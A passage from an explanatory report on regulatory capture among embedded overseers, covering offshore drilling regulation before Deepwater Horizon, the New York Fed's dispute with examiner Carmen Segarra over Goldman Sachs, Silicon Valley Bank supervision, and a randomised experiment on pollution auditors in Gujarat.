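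MMS had no rule requiring the test, let alone one on how to run or interpret it, although industry experts agreed that it was crucial for a well of this kind. BP had told the agency that it would carry one out, and no government inspector had to see the result. Several other steps had the same weakness:

| Step | MMS rule in April 2010 | What happened at Macondo |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the cement mixture | No duty to test it or report results | Some of Halliburton's own tests had shown the design was unstable |
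| Height of the cement | At least 500 feet above any layer containing oil or gas | BP's applications did not give the height of the top layer, so MMS could not check |
| Depth of the upper cement plug | No more than 1,000 feet below the seabed | MMS let BP place it 3,000 feet below |
| Overhaul of the blowout preventer, the valves meant to close off the well | Every three to five years | Some parts had last been certified in 2000 |

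Most of the agency's rules applied equally to shallow and deep wells. MMS staff said they routinely granted exemptions for deepwater work, mainly from rules on testing blowout preventers.

### Approval in under 90 minutes

The New Orleans district had one drilling engineer to review permits. The office handled between a quarter and a third of all applications for the Gulf, so he reviewed several hundred a year, or roughly one or two every working day. More than ten were for the Macondo well.

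On April 14 and 15, BP filed three applications for the last section of pipe in the well. One gave two different diameters for the pipe, and another left out a section that BP had already installed. All three listed 26 barrels of cement when BP planned to pump 60, and 26 would have been far too little to meet the agency's own rule on cement height. MMS approved all three. The mistakes did no harm, but they show that the agency was not reading the applications closely.

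On April 16 BP asked to put the upper plug 2,000 feet deeper than the rule allowed, and gave its reasons in 40 words. To set the plug there, the crew would first replace more than 8,000 feet of mud with seawater, leaving the cement at the bottom as the only barrier inside the well. MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes. The official responsible had learned from BP that it needed the depth to install a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the top of the pipe in place. He admitted to Bartlit's team that he had no training or expertise in lockdown sleeves. Nobody at MMS considered whether BP should add another barrier before removing the mud.

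The agency sometimes refused BP's requests. In March it rejected one to postpone a test of the blowout preventer. Postponing the test would have clearly breached a written requirement, which the staff knew how to enforce. They held back on matters of judgement. Some noticed risks in the well's design but said nothing, because they saw their job as checking compliance, not giving advice. One feared that MMS would hold him responsible if he recommended a design and it went wrong.

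An inspector visited the rig on April 1, less than three weeks before the explosion. The inspection report did not mention that the blowout preventer's certification was overdue, although BP's own auditors had noted this in September 2009. Bartlit's team suspected that inspectors never checked the certification, because it was missing from a checklist they considered complete. The omission probably didn't cause any deaths, because gas was already above the blowout preventer when the crew activated it, and the team concluded that the first explosions would have happened even if the device had worked perfectly.

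### Gifts, missing rules and missing expertise

Bartlit's team reported that it had found no evidence that ethical lapses at MMS played any role in the blowout. The finding takes up a few lines in a long report, and the commission had no power to compel testimony, so a favour that nobody mentioned remains possible. But the events on record can be explained without one. The agency had no rule on the test, and an official who knew nothing about lockdown sleeves accepted BP's word about them; an honest official could easily have done the same.

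MMS is better described as dependent on the company's information, as the regulator was at Davis-Besse, and in that sense it may have suffered from informational capture. The agency's financial interest in drilling could also explain why it let the rules fall behind the technology. The commission pointed out both the incentive and the outdated rules, but the order of events alone cannot show that one caused the other. MMS also had too few engineers to write technical rules for deep water.

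Most of the blame belongs to the companies. Bartlit's team traced every technical failure to management errors by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and wrote that "just putting more inspectors on the Deepwater Horizon would not have prevented this blowout." That seems right for the inspectors MMS had, who would have had no standard for judging the pressure test, but it is less obviously right for a qualified inspector. According to the same report, BP had a room in Houston that displayed the rig's live data but no policy that anyone should watch it, and a second reviewer on shore would clearly have helped during the test. A resident inspector who understood the readings and could stop work might have helped as much, but would have had to contradict an experienced crew on a rig that cost BP about $533,000 a day.

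Access was the least problematic of the five stages. MMS could visit the rig and had BP's applications, but it failed to observe that a certification was overdue and could not interpret what BP proposed. Its rules did not require BP to submit the information about the cement mixture and the pressure test.

### Splitting the agency and merging it again

Birnbaum resigned in May 2010, after less than a year in charge. The Interior Department renamed the agency in June and then split its work among three new offices. It moved royalty collection to the Office of Natural Resources Revenue in 2010. In 2011 it gave seabed leasing and environmental review to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, and inspection and enforcement to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

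The department also issued a rule requiring negative pressure tests. Operators had to submit their procedures and criteria in advance and record the results, but the rule did not specify how to interpret the results. MMS had promised to give inspectors more ethics training and to adopt controls such as a two-year waiting period for people moving between industry and government.

The reorganisation did not end the shortage of inspectors. At a congressional hearing after a separate federal investigation of the blowout, Michael Bromwich, the new head of offshore regulation, said that the number of inspectors was "nowhere near where we need to be," according to the American Geosciences Institute. GAO also found in its audit *Oil and Gas Management* that key challenges remained after the reorganisation.

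The separation of leasing from safety lasted 15 years. The department had strengthened it as recently as 2023 by moving safety oversight of offshore wind to the enforcement bureau, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026). In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would merge the two bureaus, and on July 10 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration. Royalty collection remains separate, but one director is now responsible for both leasing and safety.

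The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the text of Burgum's order, defends the change partly by saying that reviews of the disaster blamed the companies' operations and not the organisation of MMS. The reviews did mainly blame the companies, but the commission also criticised the agency's conflicting duties, and Bartlit's team found its regulations inadequate for a well like Macondo. Burgum also argues, more practically, that two bureaus had overlapping staff and duplicate management and computer systems. The trade association for offshore developers agrees, and blames the overlap for delays and inconsistent decisions.

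Opponents think the merger recreates the old problem. Leading Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation two days before Burgum signed, arguing that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Former investigators of the pre-2010 regime gave a similar warning (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

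The effect on safety is still unknown. Existing safety regulations remain in force, and the order gives the new director nine months to settle the agency's structure, including clear lines of authority for enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspection. The department counted about 11,980 oil and gas inspections in 2025 for nearly 1,300 offshore structures, or about nine each. Infrequent inspection therefore looks like less of a problem than it did in 2010, though the count doesn't measure whether staff can judge a well design.

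The new director also has to help the government lease more of the seabed. A recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades. According to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*, the merged agency proposed in August 2026 to loosen parts of a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including requirements on monitoring blowout preventers and on rigs that could drill a relief well. The proposal carries out a presidential order to develop Alaska's resources, so a separate safety bureau might have had to make it too. The department says the changes preserve safeguards and reflect what operators have learned since 2016.

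## The New York Fed's examiners inside Goldman Sachs, 2011–2014

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) supervises several of the largest American banks and keeps examiners inside them. The examiners have their own desks and phones, and at some banks half a floor to themselves. In 2026, Anthropic compared its outside evaluators to examiners like these.

The examiners at the investment bank Goldman Sachs understood their subject better than the offshore inspectors did. In 2012 they found a deal they thought improper and a gap in Goldman's rules on conflicts of interest. They discussed both for months but, as far as anyone outside knows, did not require Goldman to do anything about either. Oversight broke down inside the regulator, when the findings had to be escalated and acted on.

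This is also the least certain of the five cases, because no disaster followed that would prove the regulator wrong, and much of the evidence comes from recordings that one examiner, Carmen Segarra, secretly made.

### What Beim heard in 2009

William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim to find out why its staff had failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, could ask anyone anything, on condition that the results stayed secret. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica later described his 27-page report in a joint investigation with the radio programme This American Life.

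Beim had expected to write about finance but ended up writing about culture. Many of the dozens of employees he interviewed thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had been slow to look for problems and press the banks about them. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to Beim, the man was talking about himself and his own team. Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, which was in a footnote, and he refused.

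Employees were also afraid of their own superiors. "Until I know what my boss thinks, I don't want to tell you," one said, as quoted in This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*. Managers made decisions by consensus, and each round of vetting weakened the examiners' findings until only the most clear-cut ones reached the bank. Beim thought consensus usually improved decisions, but that it also caused delay and let managers avoid responsibility. Before the crisis, staff had given long presentations on the risks building up in the financial system. He said none of those meetings ended with anyone proposing what to do next.

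Beim advised the New York Fed to hire outspoken experts, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities," and to rate employees each year on qualities such as "willingness to contradict me." Dudley thanked him but never contacted him about the report again. The commission investigating the financial crisis made the report public in 2011 along with hundreds of other documents, and hardly anyone noticed.

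The employees Beim interviewed believed nobody outside the New York Fed would read what they said, so they had little reason to flatter it. But they were explaining a failure after the fact, and Beim had no better-run regulator to compare the New York Fed with. His report is good evidence of what employees feared, but weaker evidence that their fear caused the New York Fed to miss the crisis.

### An expert examiner at Goldman

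Congress gave the Federal Reserve more power over large banks in 2010, and the New York Fed reorganised its examiners. Until then, generalists called relationship managers had worked inside each bank and called in risk specialists when needed. Beim had reported that the specialists saw these generalists as gatekeepers. In the reorganisation, the risk specialists moved into the banks too, and the generalists became "business-line specialists," who studied how the bank made money. Both groups answered to the senior New York Fed official at the bank, but the risk specialists also had their own managers, and nobody had settled who had final authority over an examination.

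Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with regulations, joined the New York Fed as a risk specialist on October 31, 2011, and was assigned to Goldman. The Fed's senior official there was Michael Silva. He had worked at the New York Fed since 1992 and had helped Beim with his inquiry, but he had never been an examiner.

Within weeks, a Goldman executive said at a meeting that some consumer laws did not apply to clients once they were rich enough. When Segarra proposed looking into this, a New York Fed colleague told her she had not heard it. Another person present confirmed the exchange to the reporters. In December a business-line specialist asked her to change her minutes of a different meeting, and she refused. By her account, Silva told her the same day that credibility at the New York Fed depended on perceptions rather than reality. She then bought a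 small recorder and carried it on her key chain.

Her manager, Johnathon Kim, praised her analysis but told her in February 2012 that colleagues thought she had "sharper elbows." He advised her not to say "definitely" unless others agreed. Beim had warned against this kind of consensus. Kim's criticism of her manner had some basis, since the reporters heard her interrupt people, including her bosses, and sometimes sound brusque. Three people from her earlier jobs and one New York Fed colleague defended her conduct.

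Specialists at other banks had the same complaints, so personality cannot be the whole explanation. In recordings described in ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, Kim says the senior official at JPMorgan wanted to see all the information before examiners could go ahead, which "grinds everything to a halt." The New York Fed's head of supervision acknowledged a problem there.

### The Santander deal

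On the afternoon of Friday, January 6, 2012, Goldman e-mailed the examiners about a deal with Banco Santander, a large Spanish bank. The deal closed that Sunday.

European regulators were requiring banks to hold more capital to absorb losses. Santander transferred some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then return them. With fewer assets on its books, Santander needed less capital and could announce that it had met its target six months early. One New York Fed employee compared Goldman's role to "getting paid to watch a briefcase." Silva put the fee at $40 million and thought Goldman might make hundreds of millions more by trading on the shares.

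Silva called the deal "legal but shady" and "window dressing." Segarra found a clause in the agreement that seemed to require Goldman to notify the New York Fed and obtain its "no objection," which Silva had never given. He was eager to raise this with Goldman and told his team he wanted to keep the executives nervous. More than an hour into the meeting, he asked whether the requirement had "dropped out at some point." An executive said the clause existed for Goldman's own benefit and did not oblige it to get approval, and Silva did not press the matter.

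Afterwards, one examiner worried that Goldman might stop disclosing such deals, and suggested telling the firm not to mistake the team's "inquisitiveness" for criticism. Segarra saw this as fear, since the law requires banks to answer the New York Fed's questions. But the examiner's worry had some basis, because examiners can demand documents only about deals they have heard of. Goldman had volunteered this one, though only two days before it closed.

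The team then discussed a letter that would express concern without requiring anything. It is not clear whether they ever sent it. Silva thought the meeting itself had been a deterrent because "we fussed at them pretty good." The others ignored Segarra when she pointed out that Goldman might not have made the anti-money-laundering checks that the Fed's guidance called for, which could have justified something stronger than a letter.

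The Santander episode is weaker evidence of capture than it may sound. Spanish regulators had approved the deal, and Silva disliked it. The day before the meeting, he told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because the counsel did not want him asserting powers the institution lacked. Supervisors should not be able to block a lawful transaction because they find it distasteful. But the New York Fed's supervisors did have the authority to pursue the money-laundering question, and the record shows a lack of interest in doing so and no legal obstacle.

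### Did Goldman have a conflicts policy?

Segarra's main task was to establish whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest as of November 1, 2011. Goldman had recently advised El Paso, an energy company, on its sale to Kinder Morgan, while owning about $4 billion of Kinder Morgan itself. Goldman stood to gain if El Paso sold at a low price, and a Delaware judge rebuked it for how it handled the conflict.

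Her standard was SR 08-8, a Federal Reserve letter that asked large, complex banks for firm-wide compliance programmes. She collected a good deal of evidence over nearly seven months and at least 15 meetings:

- A Goldman executive told regulators in late 2011 that "there is no one policy per se."
- The divisional policies she requested arrived in March 2012, after months and a second request. Two of Goldman's six divisions had policies that dated only from December 2011, and a third had not finished its own.
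- On April 25, 2012, Gwen Libstag, who ran Goldman's conflicts group, said that the firm's policy did not define a conflict of interest.
- Morgan Stanley, the bank with which the New York Fed usually compared Goldman, had a single global policy with a definition, 20 examples, a procedure for reporting conflicts and an annual review.

ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra’s Finding on Goldman* makes this comparison and also gives Goldman's reasons. Executives said they did not want bankers to decide what counted as a conflict. Bankers were supposed to refer any doubtful deal to Libstag's group, which would judge it on its facts. This system is coherent and in some ways stricter than a written policy that leaves the judgement to the banker, but it relies on bankers to notice doubtful deals without a definition or examples to guide them. Goldman's lead banker on the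 El Paso sale owned about $340,000 of Kinder Morgan stock, and the executives admitted that they had no system for checking bankers' personal holdings.

On March 21, 2012, Segarra presented her conclusion to the risk specialists stationed at other large banks. She and another examiner who attended said that nobody disagreed. According to her complaint, as summarised in the Second Circuit's *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015), Kim also attended, and the group wanted the finding in the annual letter to Goldman. Segarra said that Silva and his deputy, Michael Koh, raised no objection when she briefed them a week later.

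Silva changed his mind in May. He told his team, in Segarra's absence, that he was considering telling Goldman it had no policy. A business-line specialist replied that there was one on the bank's website. Silva found a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct and wrote to Segarra that her claim that Goldman had no policy at all was "debatable at best." The section was a few paragraphs long and dealt with employees' personal conflicts, not conflicts arising from the firm's deals. It did not mention Libstag's group. Two former examiners who read it for ProPublica said it did not meet the Fed's guidance.

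### The meeting with Silva and the committee's decision

A week before Segarra was dismissed, Silva and Koh spent about 40 minutes trying to persuade her to drop the claim. Silva said that the New York Fed's lawyers thought she was wrong. He told her that he had lost the argument over Santander partly by insisting that the deal was fraudulent, and that he feared losing this one the same way. He asked at least seven times why she had to say there was no policy, when they could say there was a "miserable one."

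Segarra offered to go through her evidence with anyone who doubted it, and said that her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings. Near the end she agreed to write that Goldman had a very poor policy, then added that professionally she could not agree. Silva dismissed her on May 23, 2012, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability "to not substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's."

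Silva and Segarra were partly arguing about different claims. Silva objected to the statement that Goldman had no policy, which was hard to defend literally because it had several partial ones. Segarra's considered finding was that Goldman had no firm-wide policy that met the guidance. The code of conduct does not refute that, and Silva nearly conceded it by describing Goldman as having "basic pieces" of a policy to "dramatically improve." His wording also doesn't suggest that he was trying to clear Goldman. But it is troubling that he wanted her to change her judgement before it entered the record, when he could have let her submit it and overruled her in writing. Segarra suspected that her superiors did not want a formal record that might embarrass them later, but she was guessing.

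Dudley told the Senate in November 2014 that the Operating Committee had reviewed her finding and concluded that Goldman did have a policy. The committee oversees supervision of the largest banks for the whole Federal Reserve System. Its 20 members came from Washington and several regional Reserve Banks, and only five were from New York at the time. Dudley said the committee had "fully vetted" the matter and that examiners' views must be "fact based."

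He did not say what evidence the committee had considered. Segarra never appeared before it, and the New York Fed declined to say when the committee made its decision or whether it saw her documents. Because most members came from outside the New York Fed, a few captured officials there could not easily have controlled the vote. They could still have influenced what the committee heard, since its members presumably relied on the New York Fed's account of a bank its own staff had examined.

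The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds" and categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision. Goldman said it had long had "a comprehensive approach for addressing potential conflicts" and cited Silva's e-mail as proof that Segarra was wrong. It also said she had applied unsuccessfully for jobs at Goldman three times. Segarra remembered four interviews and said she had applied to most of the big banks. In September 2014 Goldman announced limits on the investments of employees who advise clients.

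### What one person's recordings can prove

Segarra recorded about 46 hours in a little under seven months, or roughly 4 per cent of a normal working schedule. She says this is everything she recorded, but she chose when to switch the recorder on and did not record some key meetings. The programme's producers then selected the extracts and edited them for pacing and clarity. Segarra approved the selection in advance, though she did not veto anything. Only she, of the people in the room, knew about the recording, so she could choose her words with an audience in mind.

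None of this casts much doubt on what the others said. The recordings prove that Libstag answered "No" when Segarra asked about a definition, and that Silva repeatedly asked her to alter her conclusion. They also prove what reason he gave for dismissing her. These facts would be hard to establish from her testimony alone, because her colleagues could have denied them.

The recordings do not establish why the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra. A supervisor might say the same things in a meeting whether he wanted to be rid of a difficult colleague or to bury a finding. The recordings also include none of the committee's deliberations and very little about whether Goldman's staff handled conflicts of interest well in practice. Silva declined to comment, citing Segarra's lawsuit and the rules on confidential supervisory information, so the only explanation available from him is what he said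 on tape.

It is also uncertain how typical these scenes were. Beim told the Senate that the recordings "illustrated in Technicolor" what he had found in 2009, and his interviews were independent of Segarra's account. But Dudley counted 36 public enforcement actions since 2009 against firms the New York Fed supervised, with $1.2 billion in fines. Those figures suggest the regulator was not too timid to act, but they don't show how many other findings examiners dropped.

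The case for capture is incomplete under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, because nobody has produced evidence that Goldman asked anyone to soften the finding or remove Segarra. Deference and friendly relations fit Kwak's concept of cultural capture better. The reporters also found at least seven former Fed examiners working at Goldman, including the one who, Segarra says, asked her to change her minutes. Studies of examiners' careers have tried to determine whether such job prospects make them lenient. But much of what happened to Segarra would be familiar to people in any organization whose managers dislike dissent.

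### The lawsuit and the Senate hearing

Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva, Koh and Kim in October 2013 under a law that protects whistleblowers at banking agencies. The New York Fed asked the judge to remove parts of her complaint from public view because they contained confidential supervisory information. The district court dismissed the suit in April 2014 because she had not stated a valid claim under the law, and it declined to take up her state-law claims (*Segarra v. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al*, Justia).

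The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in September 2015. The law covers individuals only if they work on behalf of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The judges called Segarra's argument that the three officials did so "frankly quite silly." In a separate order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), they agreed that her claim against the New York Fed also failed.

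No court decided whether her finding was correct or why she lost her job, because judges at this stage assume the facts in the complaint are true and ask only whether the law offers a remedy. Part of her difficulty was that the law protects people who report violations of a law or regulation, and SR 08-8 was only guidance. Much of what an examiner finds concerns guidance and good practice, which the law did not cover.

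Dudley appeared before a Senate subcommittee on November 21, 2014. Senators pointed out that he had spent 21 years at Goldman, and Elizabeth Warren told him "You need to fix it," according to the New York Times' *New York Fed Is Criticized on Oversight* (2014). His prepared statement, *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2014), listed the changes since the crisis. Many of them, he said, followed Beim's recommendations:

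- The New York Fed now assessed examiners partly on their willingness to share insights.
- It moved experienced senior staff into the teams at the largest banks and gave them more training.
- Examiners still had to move to a different institution after three to five years.
- Teams spent more time at headquarters and less at the banks.
- Committees drawn from the whole Federal Reserve System made the most important decisions, so that no single person or Reserve Bank could.

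Dudley presented the last of these, which included the Operating Committee, as a safeguard against capture. It protects against a lenient official in New York, but it helps an examiner whose superiors disagree with her only if her evidence reaches the committee. The day before the hearing, the Federal Reserve Board, which oversees the system from Washington, had announced reviews of this problem that would examine, among other things, whether dissenting views reached decision-makers. Its Inspector General reported in November 2016 that employees' willingness to speak up varied between Reserve Banks, and even between teams within the same bank, and depended heavily on how their leaders behaved. This evidence is broader than Segarra's tapes and suggests that her experience was neither universal nor unique.

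### A leak to a former colleague

Senators had also just learned of a leak, which subcommittee chairman Sherrod Brown raised in his opening statement (Senate Banking Committee, *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, 2015). Rohit Bansal had left the New York Fed for Goldman earlier in 2014. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, gave him confidential supervisory documents, and Bansal used such material while Goldman was advising a regional bank he had once examined. Goldman fired Bansal, and the New York Fed fired Gross.

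Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. Bansal received two years' probation, a $5,000 fine and 300 hours of community service, and Gross received one year, $2,000 and 200 hours. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016.

This is firmer evidence of harm from the revolving door than anything on Segarra's recordings, since both men admitted their part. But it concerned Goldman's work for a client, not the New York Fed's supervision of Goldman.

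The same confidentiality rules covered the leaked documents and the examinations Segarra recorded. These rules help prevent bank runs, since news that a regulator doubts a bank could start one. But they also stop outsiders from judging the examiners' work, and the public would not have heard of the dispute over Goldman if Segarra had not breached secrecy.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, collapsed on March 10, 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The San Francisco Fed supervised the bank. Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's own account, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*.

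Barr found that the supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable the bank was, and that they identified many of its problems but did not make it fix them. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Examiners noted weaknesses in its management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. In August 2022 they rated its governance deficient and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action. They worked on it for more than seven months, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

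Staff told Barr's team that in the preceding years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. No written policy required this. More than a decade after Beim's study, and at a different Reserve Bank, examiners again knew a good deal that the institution hesitated to act on.

Barr partly blamed a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and how the Fed had applied it. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had urged Congress to loosen those rules in 2015, which is some evidence of the industry action that Carpenter and Moss require. But one bank's request among many does not show that it caused the law. Barr was also judging his predecessor's policies, and Michelle Bowman, a fellow governor, questioned whether a review he had led alone was independent enough.

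### Supervision since 2025

Bowman became vice chair for supervision in June 2025 and drew a different lesson. She thought supervisors had spent too much effort on banks' paperwork and processes and too little on the financial risks that make banks fail. That month the Federal Reserve told examiners to stop considering reputational risk, meaning the danger that bad publicity poses to a bank. In the autumn it issued principles telling them to concentrate on material financial risks and not to let procedures and documentation distract them. It also said they should generally rely on a bank's internal auditors, if those auditors have a satisfactory rating, to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem.

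Bowman's criticism is partly right, because the San Francisco supervisors were too slow to pursue interest-rate risk, a financial danger. Segarra herself had thought Silva's interest in reputational risk "fuzzy." Yet under the new principles her own finding, a missing policy with no immediate financial loss attached, would probably not have led to much action either. Relying on internal auditors also gives up some independent verification. At Davis-Besse, the company's auditors had praised a cleaning they never watched.

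The Federal Reserve Board also planned to cut its supervision and regulation staff in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. The cut would leave fewer people to read reports from the examiners whom the regional Reserve Banks place inside large firms, though it would not directly reduce the number of those examiners.

In November 2025 the Board approved another change, which reduced the consequences of a bad rating. Large banks receive separate ratings for capital, liquidity (how readily they can raise cash) and governance. Previously, a bank with one deficient rating lost its "well managed" status and faced limits on expansion. Now it keeps the status unless it has two deficient ratings or one in the lowest grade. Barr, who was still a governor, voted against the change. In August 2022, seven months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, examiners had rated it deficient only in governance,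 and not in the lowest grade, so it would have counted as well managed under the new rule.

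## What has been tried against capture, and what the evidence shows

Most of the five failures led to new rules, but no agency introduced them in a way that let anyone measure their effect. Agencies tend to change everything at once after a disaster, which leaves nothing to compare the result with. The better evidence comes from pollution auditors in India, auditors of factories that supply Western brands, Australian nursing-home inspectors and examiners of small American banks. Most of them visit rather than work on site, so the findings apply only in part to resident inspectors.

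### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most informative test is a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where a pollution control board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court judged the board's own inspections insufficient and ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit as well. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the board.

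The court had tried to limit this conflict of interest with safeguards listed in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Audit teams had to requalify every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. The board could strike off an auditor who filed an inaccurate report. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, a tighter limit than the NRC now sets for its resident inspectors.

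The safeguards did little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, and plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. Taking the readings properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all of them. The three-year limit could not fix this, because an auditor who had to leave one plant needed another to hire him, and a reputation for leniency helped him get hired. The board thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. The industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board ignored them.

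Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the system at some plants but not at others. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random to follow new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- Assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
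- Payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Re-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year only, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

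The accuracy score compared each of the auditor's readings with the re-check:

score = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings

Biochemical oxygen demand, for example, measures how much oxygen a plant's waste will use up in a river. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, the re-checks found an average of 191 and a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 28 at a plant where the re-check found 191 would score (28 − 191) ÷ 203, or about −0.8. A perfectly accurate auditor would score zero. The researchers averaged the scores for water and for air separately and then took the mean of the two.

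Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. This gave the researchers a measure of how much auditors misreported under each system:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as legal, minus the share the re-checks found legal | 29 percentage points | about 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
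| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that re-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |

The dust readings are the clearest evidence that auditors were inventing numbers. Under the old system, they reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, while the re-checks found 59 per cent over it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the re-checked readings did not. This rules out two other explanations for the clustering, that plants clean up exactly as much as the law demands or that the industry had persuaded the government to set a convenient limit. A figure slightly inside the limit was probably the easiest one to write down, since it attracted no attention and required no measurement.

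Incompetence does not explain the old reports either. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. The share of readings these firms reported as legal was about 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. The firms knew how to measure pollution and did it when the terms of the job changed. This comparison comes closer to isolating the cause of capture than any other evidence.

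### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at 408 plants. Plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, and nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but most still exceeded the limits.

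The board's enforcement habits explain this. It sent closure notices or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the excess was under one and a half times. Only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. In terms of the five stages, the experiment repaired the flow of information to a regulator that was already willing to act, at least on extreme cases. Better reports would have helped less at the New York Fed, where the finding already existed and the dispute was over what to do with it.

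Part of the estimated effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants that were under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top one per cent of readings, the estimated reduction in pollution fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations. They also estimated the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive.

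### What the experiment leaves uncertain

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not say which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors who get higher pay can take the money without auditing better. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win work, even when someone re-checks a few readings. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the work.

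Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. When this pay took effect at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This comparison relies on timing, not random assignment. The jump may also mean that some auditors had become careless during the first year, when their pay did not depend on accuracy, although the researchers attribute that year's falling readings to cleaner plants. Re-checks also seem to have had a separate effect, since auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at their old-system plants.

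The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test whether plants would agree to pay into one. Around 30 per cent of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year under either system.

Most embedded overseers who work for governments already have two of the four reforms. The plant does not choose its resident inspector or pay his salary directly. But they rarely have re-checks, in which someone unconnected with the inspector repeats part of his work, as the colleges did in Gujarat. In 1977 the NRC's planners wanted inspectors to repeat the plant's measurements, but that would check the plant rather than the inspectors.

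Re-checks worked there because pollution is measurable and changes little in ten days. Nobody can repeat a judgement about a bank's conflicts policy in the same way, though a second examiner could read the same evidence. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need a long time to learn the business, as financial auditors do. Their results apply most directly to oversight that a firm buys for itself, such as the accountants' examinations under the SEC's custody rule.

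### Other remedies and their costs

Regulators have mostly relied on other measures. These differ in which failure they can prevent and in how much expertise they cost:

| Measure | Main target | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and pay from a common pool | Capture through money | Small, if assignments last long enough |
| Re-checks of the overseer's work | Capture and carelessness | None, but someone must pay for them |
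| Limits on years at one site | Capture through relationships | High: knowledge of the site leaves with the inspector |
| Recusal and cooling-off periods | Capture through job prospects | Moderate: recruiting from industry becomes harder |
| Teams and reviews across firms | Capture of one inspector or team | Moderate: reviewers know each firm less well |
| Separate channels for dissent | Capture or timidity among superiors | None |
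| Unannounced and irregular visits | Evasion | None, though some trips are wasted |
| Inspectors general | Corruption, usually after the fact | None |

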